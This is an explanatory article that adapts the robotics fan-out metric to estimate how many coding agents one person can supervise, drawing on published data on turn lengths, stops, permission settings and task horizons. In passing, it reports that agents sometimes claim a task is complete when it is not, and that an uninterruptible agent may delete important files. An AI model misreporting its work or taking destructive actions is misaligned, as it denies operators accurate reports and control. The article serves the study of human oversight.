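# Neglect tolerance and interaction time for language-model software agents

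## Fan-out and the two times it is built from

A software agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task on a computer, by writing code or operating a screen. A person who gives an agent a task has to wait while it works, and some developers use that time to start another agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and assigns them a user-interface feature, a server bug and a set of tests. The bug session stops with a question while the other two continue. The developer answers the question, reviews the feature when that session finishes, and asks it to add a dark theme.

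Even enthusiasts usually run only a few agent sessions at once. Among 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft Research, eight usually ran three and most ran between two and four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, though one also described sending small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. The study recruited only people with long practice in running more than two sessions side by side. According to VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow* (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, runs five sessions in numbered terminal tabs and relies on system notifications to learn which one needs his input. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents in a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals preferred a predictable single-agent setup to a complex one with several agents.

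Robotics researchers faced the same question in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several search-and-rescue robots. A group at Brigham Young University defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work. They estimated it from how long the person can leave a robot alone and how long it takes to attend to it. The estimate is attractive for software agents because it needs little data. Whether it applies to them depends on how these two times are defined and how well the formula worked for robots.

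The operator is the one person who supervises the agents. A run is a stretch of agent work between two human inputs. It ends in a stop, which may be a question, a request for permission, a report that the task is done, an error, or an interruption by the operator.

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. An agent with a long neglect time has high neglect tolerance. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives neglect time from a curve that plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since anyone last paid attention to it. The curve slopes downward, and the neglect time is the point at which it reaches the lowest effectiveness the operator will accept. A stricter operator therefore gets a shorter neglect time from the same robot.

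Activity time is how long an agent makes effective progress after an instruction, whether or not anyone is watching. Olsen and Wood distinguished it from neglect time in *Fan-out* (2004). Their example is a user who distrusts a robot's odometer and watches it travel to make sure it stops in the right place. The robot is active the whole time, but the user is not neglecting it. Similarly, a developer who reads along while an agent edits files is not free to do anything else, even though the agent is working.

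Interaction time is the operator's side of the account, the time to notice, understand, decide and instruct at one stop.

### Two formulas

Olsen and Goodrich started from the share of the operator's time that a single robot takes up, which they called robot attention demand. A robot that runs unattended for a neglect time *NT* and then needs an interaction time *IT* has a demand of *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*). Fan-out is the reciprocal:

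$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains that, in this common form, the ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

In an invented example, an agent works 20 minutes between stops, and each stop takes 5 minutes of the operator's time. Fan-out is then 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. The operator attends to agent A from minute 0 to minute 5, then to B, C, D and E for five minutes each, and finishes with E at minute 25. By then, agent A has worked alone for 20 minutes and stops, and the round begins again. Each agent takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, a fifth of the operator's time, so five agents take up all of it. A sixth would not increase the total work done, because one agent would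 always be waiting its turn.

Olsen and Wood wrote the formula differently:

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

Here *AT* is activity time and *O*, for overlap, is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active. Driving a car is one extreme, because the car moves nearly all the time the driver is steering it, so *O* is close to 1, and its neglect time is close to zero. Activity time is therefore about equal to interaction time, and fan-out is about 1, meaning that a driver can operate only one car at a time. A factory robot is at the other extreme. It does nothing during a day of setup (*O* = 0) and then runs for days or months.

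Substituting the second equation into the first gives *FO* = *NT*/*IT* + *O*. The two formulas agree when overlap is complete and otherwise differ by 1 − *O*, which is never more than one agent. In the invented example with no overlap, Olsen and Wood's version gives 4 and the common form gives 5. Both are correct, because they count different things. The common form counts all five agents the operator manages in the timetable above. Olsen and Wood's ratio gives the average number working, which is four because one agent is always stopped for its five minutes of attention. Olsen and Wood also measured fan-out this way in their experiments.

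A coding agent that has stopped for an answer does nothing while the operator reads and thinks, so its overlap is near zero. An agent that keeps working while the operator looks through its log has an overlap nearer 1. The difference matters mainly when runs are short. If an agent works only 5 minutes between 5-minute stops, the common form gives 2 and the other gives 1, so the operator is handling two agents to keep one of them working.

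Researchers still size fleets this way. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots who supervise drones through a mixed-reality display, used *AT*/*IT* to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, taking activity time as the average interval between required interactions. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) inverts the ratio to estimate how much of one operator's time ten robot arms would take. Based on times measured on a single robot, the estimates ranged from 8.5% for the easiest of four tasks to 30.8% for the most demanding. The paper warns that averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and this applies to every figure that either formula produces, including the five agents above.

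### The four parts of interaction time

Interaction time is the harder of the two quantities to measure, because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood split it into at least four parts. Monitoring and selection means looking over all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next. Context switching means recovering that robot's goals and problems. Problem solving means analysing the situation and planning what to do, and command expression means using the controls to convey the plan. For the developer with three sessions, the four parts are noticing which terminal has stopped producing output, remembering what that session was for, reading the change and deciding what is wrong with it, and typing the reply.

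The list had appeared a year earlier under other names (subtask selection, context acquisition, planning and expression), with guesses about how each part would behave. Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort of selection to grow at least logarithmically with the number of robots. They compared three ways of organising selection. The system can present each robot in turn, which takes no effort from the operator but leaves urgent cases waiting. It can show all the robots and let the operator choose, which leads to better choices but takes more effort. Or it can compute which robot most needs help and send the operator there, which works only as well as the computed measure, since a robot with a broken wheel would come up repeatedly when the right decision is to abandon it. Cherny's notifications use this third method.

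Alerts do not remove the second part, however. An operator whom the system sends straight to a robot still has to work out what is going on there, and may take longer because they don't know why the system picked that robot. Olsen and Goodrich judged that context acquisition was probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do, but they had not measured it. One of the Microsoft developers described a similar problem, being unable to remember or even find the instructions given in one window when returning to it after concentrating on another.

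### Races in a simulated maze

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots in a maze. The user had to get robots to touch every target as fast as possible, using a map that showed only the areas robots had already visited. The user directed every robot the same way, by dragging a small square to where it should go, but the robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles. The "simple" robot headed straight for the square and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot deflected off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to the square, so it got stuck in dead ends. The "plan" robot computed a shortest path around everything within its sensor range, so it could get past small dead ends but not large ones.

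Activity time was simple to record. It ran from a command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave each user many more robots than anyone could handle and averaged the number that were moving. Adding robots one at a time until performance stopped improving would have been more direct, but it takes several runs at every team size. Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort, to avoid claiming that it was an exact time. If the formula is right, interaction effort should depend only on the interface and be the same for all three robots.

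The main tests were races. Olsen and Wood had found that students they paid individually tended to take the money without trying hard, so they put eight people in a room with identical workstations and gave cash prizes to the first three finishers in each race. In Test 1, each participant ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets, in mazes with an obstacle density of 35%. Test 2 was the same except that the density was 22%.

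| Test | Robot | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (35% obstacles) | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 1 | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 1 | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 2 (22% obstacles) | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 2 | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 2 | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out in Test 1 was more than three times as high for the cleverest robot as for the simplest, while interaction effort stayed near 3. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the robot types in either test, and took this as support for the formula.

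Fan-out, as they measured it, is the total time that robots spent moving divided by the length of the race. Activity time is that same total divided by the number of commands. Dividing activity time by fan-out cancels the total and leaves the length of the race divided by the number of commands, which is the average gap between commands. (The match with the table is approximate because an average of ratios differs a little from a ratio of averages.) The equation *FO* = *AT*/*IT* was therefore almost certain to hold arithmetically. The races tested whether people keep issuing commands at the same pace when their robots get better, and they mostly did.

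Motivation mattered so much because the gap between commands equals interaction time only if the operator is busy throughout. An operator who daydreams lengthens the gap, and so does one who has run out of useful things for the robots to do, which Olsen and Wood called task saturation. They encountered this early on, when all the robots started in one corner and crowded each other.

"Near 3" is also imprecise. In Test 2, effort was about a quarter higher for bounce robots than for plan robots, but this was treated as no difference. In Test 3, Olsen and Wood repeated Test 1 on a smaller display that forced users to scroll. Effort rose by a similar amount, 25% for bounce robots and 26% for plan robots, which they attributed to the worse interface. A null result with eight participants does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

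The simple robots in Test 3 did not fit the pattern because their effort rose by 46%. Their fan-out was only 1.12, and Olsen and Wood observed that users steered a single robot almost continuously and planned very little.

Test 4 varied the robots' speed. Fan-out for Simple robots fell from 2.54 at the lowest speed to 0.89 at the highest, where users could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Fan-out for Bounce robots fell from 4.44 to 1.62 across a wider range of speeds. Fan-out fell because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner and so needs its next command sooner.

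Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of output, and Olsen and Goodrich had already noted that slowing a robot down can raise its neglect time. Suppose the agent in the invented example becomes twice as fast and finishes the same piece of work in 10 minutes. Fan-out drops from 5 to 10/5 + 1 = 3. But the operator still handles one stop every five minutes, or twelve an hour, and each stop still releases one piece of work, so three fast agents produce as much as five slow ones did.

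### Measuring neglect time with and without a user

Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time before they turned to activity time. Without a user involved, they put a robot at a random place in the maze, gave it a random goal, and recorded how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results did not fit the formula. When they went back to the videotapes of people at work, they found that the times measured without a user were consistently too long.

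They gave three reasons. First, users could see trouble coming and redirected a robot well before it reached a dead end. Second, users did not trust the robots with small difficulties, so they set nearer goals that they felt sure the robot could reach, which made its runs shorter. Third, the measurements did not show how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention to it. The first two reasons reflect a difference between how long a robot can run alone and how long someone lets it run. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) bases a revised formula on that difference. Measuring activity time in actual use avoids the problem, but the resulting figure no longer describes the robot by itself.

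Crandall and colleagues tested real users while controlling how soon they could return to a neglected robot. Forty students drove simulated robots through mazes under one of three schemes: steering with a joystick, giving an instruction for the next intersection, or laying down a series of waypoints. Students could attend to a robot for as long as they liked. When they left it, they were locked out for a random period, from 10 to 60 seconds for waypoint robots and from 5 to 30 for intersection robots, and had to drive a second robot or do two-digit arithmetic in the meantime. The computer logged progress towards the goal as a fraction of what the robot could have made at top speed. Data from many lockouts were pooled to produce one curve for how performance decays under neglect and another for how it recovers once the operator returns. After 30 seconds alone, a waypoint robot was still working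 at about 40% of capacity, while the other two kinds were at or near zero. Neglect time and interaction time can be read from the two curves after choosing a performance threshold. The lockout prevents an anxious operator from returning early, although the operator's caution can still affect the instructions given to the robot beforehand.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

Dividing one average by another gives a number of agents only under certain conditions. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) explicitly assumed that the operator attends to one robot at a time, that the robots' tasks are independent, and that the measurements come from the task in question. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the metric also omits false alarms, which take up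 attention without any benefit. Four conditions matter most for software agents.

- The agents are independent. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. When they used measurements from single robots to predict how fast teams of three would finish, the predictions came close in easy mazes. In complex mazes, with robots that needed frequent instruction, teams finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the overloaded operators parked robots in different regions and moved whichever one was near the next goal. Dependence worked in the operator's favour there. It can also do the reverse: one of the Microsoft developers found that reconciling the overlapping work of several agents took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

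- Loss of progress is visible. In the mazes a robot in trouble stood still, and the user could see it at a glance. Olsen and Wood conceded that progress is harder to judge in a more intelligent robot, and Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that closes in quickly on its target while driving into a dead end. A coding agent on the wrong track goes on editing files and running commands, and from a distance this looks the same as good work.

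- The tasks are similar. Fan-out belongs to a robot, an interface and a task together: with fewer obstacles in the maze, the same plan robots went from 5.11 to 9.09. For mixed teams Crandall and colleagues replaced the formula with a check that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose that one of the five invented agents has a harder task, and that its stops take 10 minutes where the others' take 5. Each of the other four must now run alone for 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 25 minutes, and they stop after 20. The operator has to drop one agent.

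- Interaction time stays the same however many agents there are. Olsen and Wood doubted this themselves, since more robots mean more monitoring and more switching, and Test 4 bore them out: the bounce robots' interaction effort was 2.53 at a fan-out of 1.62 and 3.51 at a fan-out of 4.44. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stop takes 5 minutes with one agent and half a minute more for every agent added. With five agents a stop then takes 7 minutes, and the formula gives 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9, which is fewer than the five that the operator is trying to run. With four agents a stop takes 6.5 minutes and the formula gives about 4.1, so four is the most that fits.

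## How long software agents run before they stop

The agent in the invented example works 20 minutes between stops, but most runs of real coding agents are far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds for Claude Code, although at the peak one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Neither number can be used directly in the fan-out formula, because a short run may mean that the agent finished quickly or that the operator lost patience with it, and a long run may consist mostly of waiting.

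### What a session log records

An agent session can be in any of six states, and some are much easier to identify from a log of commands and messages than others.

| State of the session | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Working | Output, commands and their times |
| Asking the operator a question | The question and the time at which work ended |
| Awaiting permission | The request and the reply, if the product stores them |
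| Reporting completion | The report and the time at which work ended |
| Stalled | A gap, or the same command over and over, with no label |
| Working on the wrong thing | The same entries as for "working" |

Agents sometimes report that a task is complete when it isn't. Signs of stalling are ambiguous, because a ten-minute gap in activity could be a hung process or a slow test suite that will finish normally. An agent that has misunderstood its task shows no sign of it.

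These gaps matter because a log gives the time between human inputs, which is not the same as neglect time. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of measures for people working with machines, notes that researchers interpret neglect tolerance in many ways. One interpretation is the time until the machine's performance falls below expectation, which is close to Olsen and Goodrich's definition. Another is the time a machine operates without user intervention, which is the only one a log can supply.

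A run can be shorter or longer than the neglect time. It is shorter if the operator interrupts an agent that was doing well, or if a rule makes the agent stop and ask, because the run then ends before the agent's performance has dropped. It is longer if the agent continues after it has stopped making progress. Suppose the agent in the invented example misreads its instructions in minute 6 and continues until minute 20. The log shows a 20-minute run, which with 5-minute stops gives a fan-out of 20/5 + 1 = 5. The neglect time was only 6 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 6/5 + 1 = 2.2.

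A log therefore measures something closer to activity time, and it overstates even that, because it includes time after the agent has stopped making progress.

### Turn lengths in Claude Code

Anthropic had two sources of data. The first, its public API, covers thousands of customers who build their own agents, but it shows only single actions because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions. The second, Claude Code, is a single product used mostly for software engineering, but Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. All of Anthropic's duration figures come from interactive Claude Code sessions.

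The unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes the task, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. A request for permission does not end the turn, although by default Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. Each approval is a human input, so a turn can contain several runs. If a developer approves four commands during a turn, that turn contains five runs, and its length overstates how long the developer could have been away.

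The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds during the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The growth was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A hypothetical developer who starts 100 turns a day would see a turn at least that long about once every ten working days.

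After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. The growth in users alone can lower the figure, even if no individual works differently. If the newcomers start as many turns as the existing users but never have a long one, the 99.9th percentile of the combined group is the 99.8th percentile of the old group. A change in who was using the product could likewise account for part of the earlier rise.

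Independent measurements in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, with data to late April 2026, agree with Anthropic's about the middle of the distribution but differ in the tail. They come from Claude Code activity records at companies that are customers of Jellyfish, which sells analytics for engineering teams. The median turn lasted 1 minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one, so 1 minute is the lowest value a turn can have. The median is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds but adds no precision.

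The 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's figure, and the definitions may explain some of the difference. Jellyfish ends a turn just before the next human input, while Anthropic ends it when the agent stops. Jellyfish's measure, which it calls wall time, also includes gaps in which the agent was inactive, so an agent that finishes during its user's lunch break could appear to run until the user comes back.

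The fan-out formula needs a mean, which is well above the median in a distribution this lopsided. From Jellyfish's percentiles, the mean would be about 1.6 minutes if every turn were as short as its percentile band allows. It would be a little over 6 minutes if every turn were as long as its band allows and the top thousandth averaged three hours. With the invented 5-minute stop, the common form of the formula gives between 1.3 and 2.2 agents.

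That range would be a poor forecast for somebody who runs several agents at once. Most of these turns probably come from people who are watching and conversing with one session, and they have little reason to hand over a long piece of work. Their stops are presumably short as well. The figures describe Claude Code use overall, and a developer who wants to leave an agent alone for 20 minutes will write a different kind of instruction.

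### What fills the longest turns

Jellyfish examined a small sample of turns from the top thousandth. One agent had been "running" for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish also read the text of code changes from long sessions that built new features, and concluded that work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of idle waits. Authentication features had the lowest share of idle time.

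An agent waiting for a test suite doesn't need the operator's attention, so the wait does lengthen neglect time. But because running times include these waits, adding agents to fill the operator's day gets less extra work done than the running times suggest. If the agents share a build system, adding more may only lengthen its queue.

Jellyfish reports an average of 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes) for turns in the top thousandth by duration, compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile, a ratio of about 20. It describes commits as scaling roughly in line with duration, but a turn in the top group lasts at least 94 times as long as the median turn. On this evidence, output per minute is lower in the longest turns, although commits are a crude measure because one can contain a single line or a whole feature.

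Jellyfish also divides turns by supervision, which it defines as the share of a turn during which the human is actively involved. Supervision was low, at 30% or less, in 83% of the turns in the top thousandth and in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of this follows from the definition. Two minutes of human involvement is half of a four-minute turn but 2% of a 94-minute one, so only the longer turn counts as low supervision.

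### Why agents stop, and why people stop them

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. The most common were these:

| Claude stopped in order to | Share | The user interrupted because | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Claude lacked technical context or needed correcting | 32% |
| Collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hung or did too much | 17% |
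| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| Ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| Get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Several of these causes have little to do with how capable the model is. An operator can remove one by supplying the credentials at the start, and may remove another by giving the agent access to the test results. Together the two account for a third of the stops in the left-hand column. A good agent asks a question when a request is vague, while a worse agent might guess and keep going. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Escalation frequency (how often an agent asks the operator for a decision, information or permission) can therefore rise as a model gets better at detecting gaps in its information.

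Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the result. Operators who hope to fill the day with a few large tasks may therefore find that doubling the size of a task does not double the time between questions.

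The right-hand column shows why an interruption is a poor marker for the end of neglect time. The 32% who supplied context or a correction may have caught an agent whose work had fallen below standard or was about to. The 14% who had enough help, or wanted to take over the next step, ended runs that were going well. The 17% who found Claude slow, hung or excessive include people who noticed a stalled session, which they could only do by looking at it.

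However, interruptions can't explain why the median turn is so short. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, and the rest end because Claude finishes or asks something. Even if every interrupted turn was shorter than the median and would otherwise have gone on for hours, the median without interruptions would only rise to the current 59th percentile. In Jellyfish's data, even the 95th percentile is only 8 minutes.

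### Permission settings

Claude Code users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its account, new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

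This explanation is plausible, and it implies that comparing interruption rates across permission settings is a poor way to judge how often agents go wrong. Suppose an agent is about to edit a file that it should leave alone. Under manual approval the developer refuses the request, while under auto-approval the developer has to interrupt the agent. Only the second case adds to the interruption rate, even though the mistake and the correction are the same.

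The figures for experience also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so a user needed about five sessions every day to reach 750. Users this active may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. Anthropic adds that more experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may come from people changing default settings they never liked.

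A permission setting can change fan-out without any change in the agent. Suppose the invented agent, which works for 20 minutes and then stops for 5, is set to ask for permission every four minutes, and each request takes the operator half a minute. It makes four requests before the final stop, so the operator spends 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 minutes on each piece of work, and fan-out falls from 5 to 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9. If the operator then allows all commands that only read files, and this removes half the requests, fan-out rises to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3.

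Stops increased fivefold in the stricter setting, but the operator's time increased by only 40%, because permission requests are quick. Escalation frequency alone is therefore a poor measure of workload, though it determines how often the operator has to be available. An agent that asks for permission every four minutes will sit idle whenever the operator is handling a five-minute stop by another agent. Rules that require browser agents to get confirmation, for example before a purchase, have the same effect.

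Turning off approval requests removes the operator's chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. Auto-approval immediately lengthens the runs in the log, but it lengthens neglect time in the strict sense only if the actions the agent takes without approval are good enough to leave alone.

### How long the agent can manage, and how long the operator thinks it can

Perkins and colleagues distinguish how long a robot can operate on its own from how long the human estimates it can, two quantities that neglect time combines. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between ability and estimate widens. As Perkins and colleagues had predicted, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out in their study.

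The plain ratio of activity time to interaction time shows why either kind of misjudgement does harm. The invented agent can work for 20 minutes, so with 5-minute stops and no overlap, an average of four agents can be at work. If a nervous operator returns after 12 minutes, the average drops to 12/5 = 2.4. If an overconfident operator returns after 40 minutes, each agent has worked for 20 minutes and been idle for another 20. With five agents, each works for 20 minutes out of every 45, so on average only about 2.2 are working.

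The overconfident case also shows how the older formula can exaggerate. Someone who records the 40 minutes of absence as neglect time will calculate 40/5 + 1 = 9 agents. The operator can visit nine agents in turn, but each agent works for only 20 minutes after a visit, so the average number working is four. As the absence gets longer, the calculated figure rises without limit, while the average stays at four. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), a follow-up in a new test domain, also found the new model more accurate, and reports that after calibration for measurement error it is bounded, unlike the earlier models.

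Measuring the two quantities separately requires an unusual experiment, such as the escape room game described in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025). A player directs simulated robots to find keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player estimates during each interaction how long that robot will work alone, and then can't watch it. The overview shows only paths projected from the player's estimates, with countdown timers as reminders. The robot moves in a straight line at a known speed, so the time it can actually work alone is easy to calculate.

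The second version has walls, other traffic and queues of commands, so the calculation becomes an estimate. If the player steps in early, the software adds the time the robot had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path, assuming no change of route. This method cannot work for a coding agent, which has no planned path of known length and whose developer may have interrupted it because the plan was bad.

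The testbed also avoids the hardest of the six session states by treating any activity by a robot as acceptable performance, so a robot that carries the wrong key across the map counts as working. This is reasonable for counting active robots, but it makes self-sufficient time in the escape room a measure of how long a robot can stay busy. Software agents' logs already record that fairly well.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than older models did. Perkins concludes that scalability depends on how well the operator's pattern of attention matches what the robots can do, and that greater autonomy alone is not enough. If this carries over to coding agents, a better language model would raise fan-out only after users had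 learned how long they could leave the agent unattended. They would have to relearn this with each release and for each kind of task.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic interprets its own data as showing a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, the run lengths in today's logs understate what operators could safely allow, and fan-out could rise without better models. Alternatively, runs may be short because the tasks are small or because supervisors have good reason to be careful.

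Anthropic argues that capability alone doesn't determine the length of turns. If it did, each model release should have produced a jump, but the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly between October and January, through several releases. The argument is fair, but the published curve is a seven-day average, users adopt new models gradually, and faster models shorten turns, so some of a release's effect would be hard to see. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile did jump after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, rising above 150 minutes before settling near 90, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100. People seem to have tried longer runs with the new model and then gone back to their old habits, though the data don't show whether they went back because the long runs disappointed them.

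The other argument uses data on Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results evidently could improve with less intervention. But the models also improved during those months, and better models would produce both changes even if there had been no slack to begin with. The count is also per session, so the time between interventions grew only if sessions shortened by a smaller proportion, if at all.

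METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic also contrasts its turn lengths with this estimate, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, since the estimate measures task difficulty and turn length measures elapsed time.

Small tasks surely explain many of the turns near the median length. Someone who asks for a variable to be renamed gets a short turn from any model. Casual use is a less likely explanation, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report. People who use it that much and still have a median turn of under a minute are probably choosing to work in small steps, perhaps out of habit or because small steps are easier to check.

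OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an automated classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's researchers, who have early access to strong models. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would need to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 in several of these groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially as tasks grow more complex.

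The figure is also consistent with the other interpretation. It covers only successful tasks, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain, and it counts one remark in the first minute the same as ten corrections spread over a day. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, and close to half of the successful tasks had none. Comparing success rates with and without intervention would not show which interpretation is right, because people step in when they see trouble, so the assisted tasks would look worse even if the help was essential.

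OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour. This is about 25 agent-hours, equivalent to roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. The figure is an average, so it would be the same if a few people ran dozens of agents and the rest ran none. It also doesn't measure how long any agent worked between inputs.

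In Jellyfish's data, long turns with low supervision produced about 11,800 net lines of code on average, eleven times as many as long turns with high supervision. This may not be a reason to supervise agents less. Jellyfish warns that the tasks may differ and that low supervision may go with sessions in which the agent drifts from the goal, and nobody had checked the quality of the extra code.

These sources establish that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how long an agent runs, which is also Anthropic's broader conclusion. The size of any overhang remains unknown because every log stops when the operator steps in. Crandall and colleagues avoided this problem with robots by locking operators out. A similar trial with coding agents would block the operator from intervening in a random share of sessions and have independent reviewers grade the work at fixed intervals. It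 would have to use copies of the real files, since an agent that nobody can interrupt may delete something important.

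## Whether task horizons predict unattended running time

Session logs cannot show how long an agent could have continued without its operator. METR tests agents without human help, so its results seem to provide this information. It reports a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026, METR reported a task horizon of "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. If an operator could really leave an agent alone for 16 hours, and each stop took 5 minutes (an invented figure), fan-out would be 960/5 + 1 = 193 agents.

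METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act autonomously. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives the same warning before extrapolating the trend in horizons. Getting from a horizon to a neglect time takes three conversions: from human time to the agent's clock time, from a 50% success rate to the rate the operator needs, and from benchmark tasks to real work.

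### How METR computes a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that a task typically had about four human attempts, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's value.

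The agent then makes six separate runs at each task, alone, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

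An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but it may succeed or fail consistently on a particular task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who hands over such a task is therefore mainly uncertain about which kind it is, and restarting the agent after a failure will often produce the same failure.

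### Values at the edge of the test

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart, it also added a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

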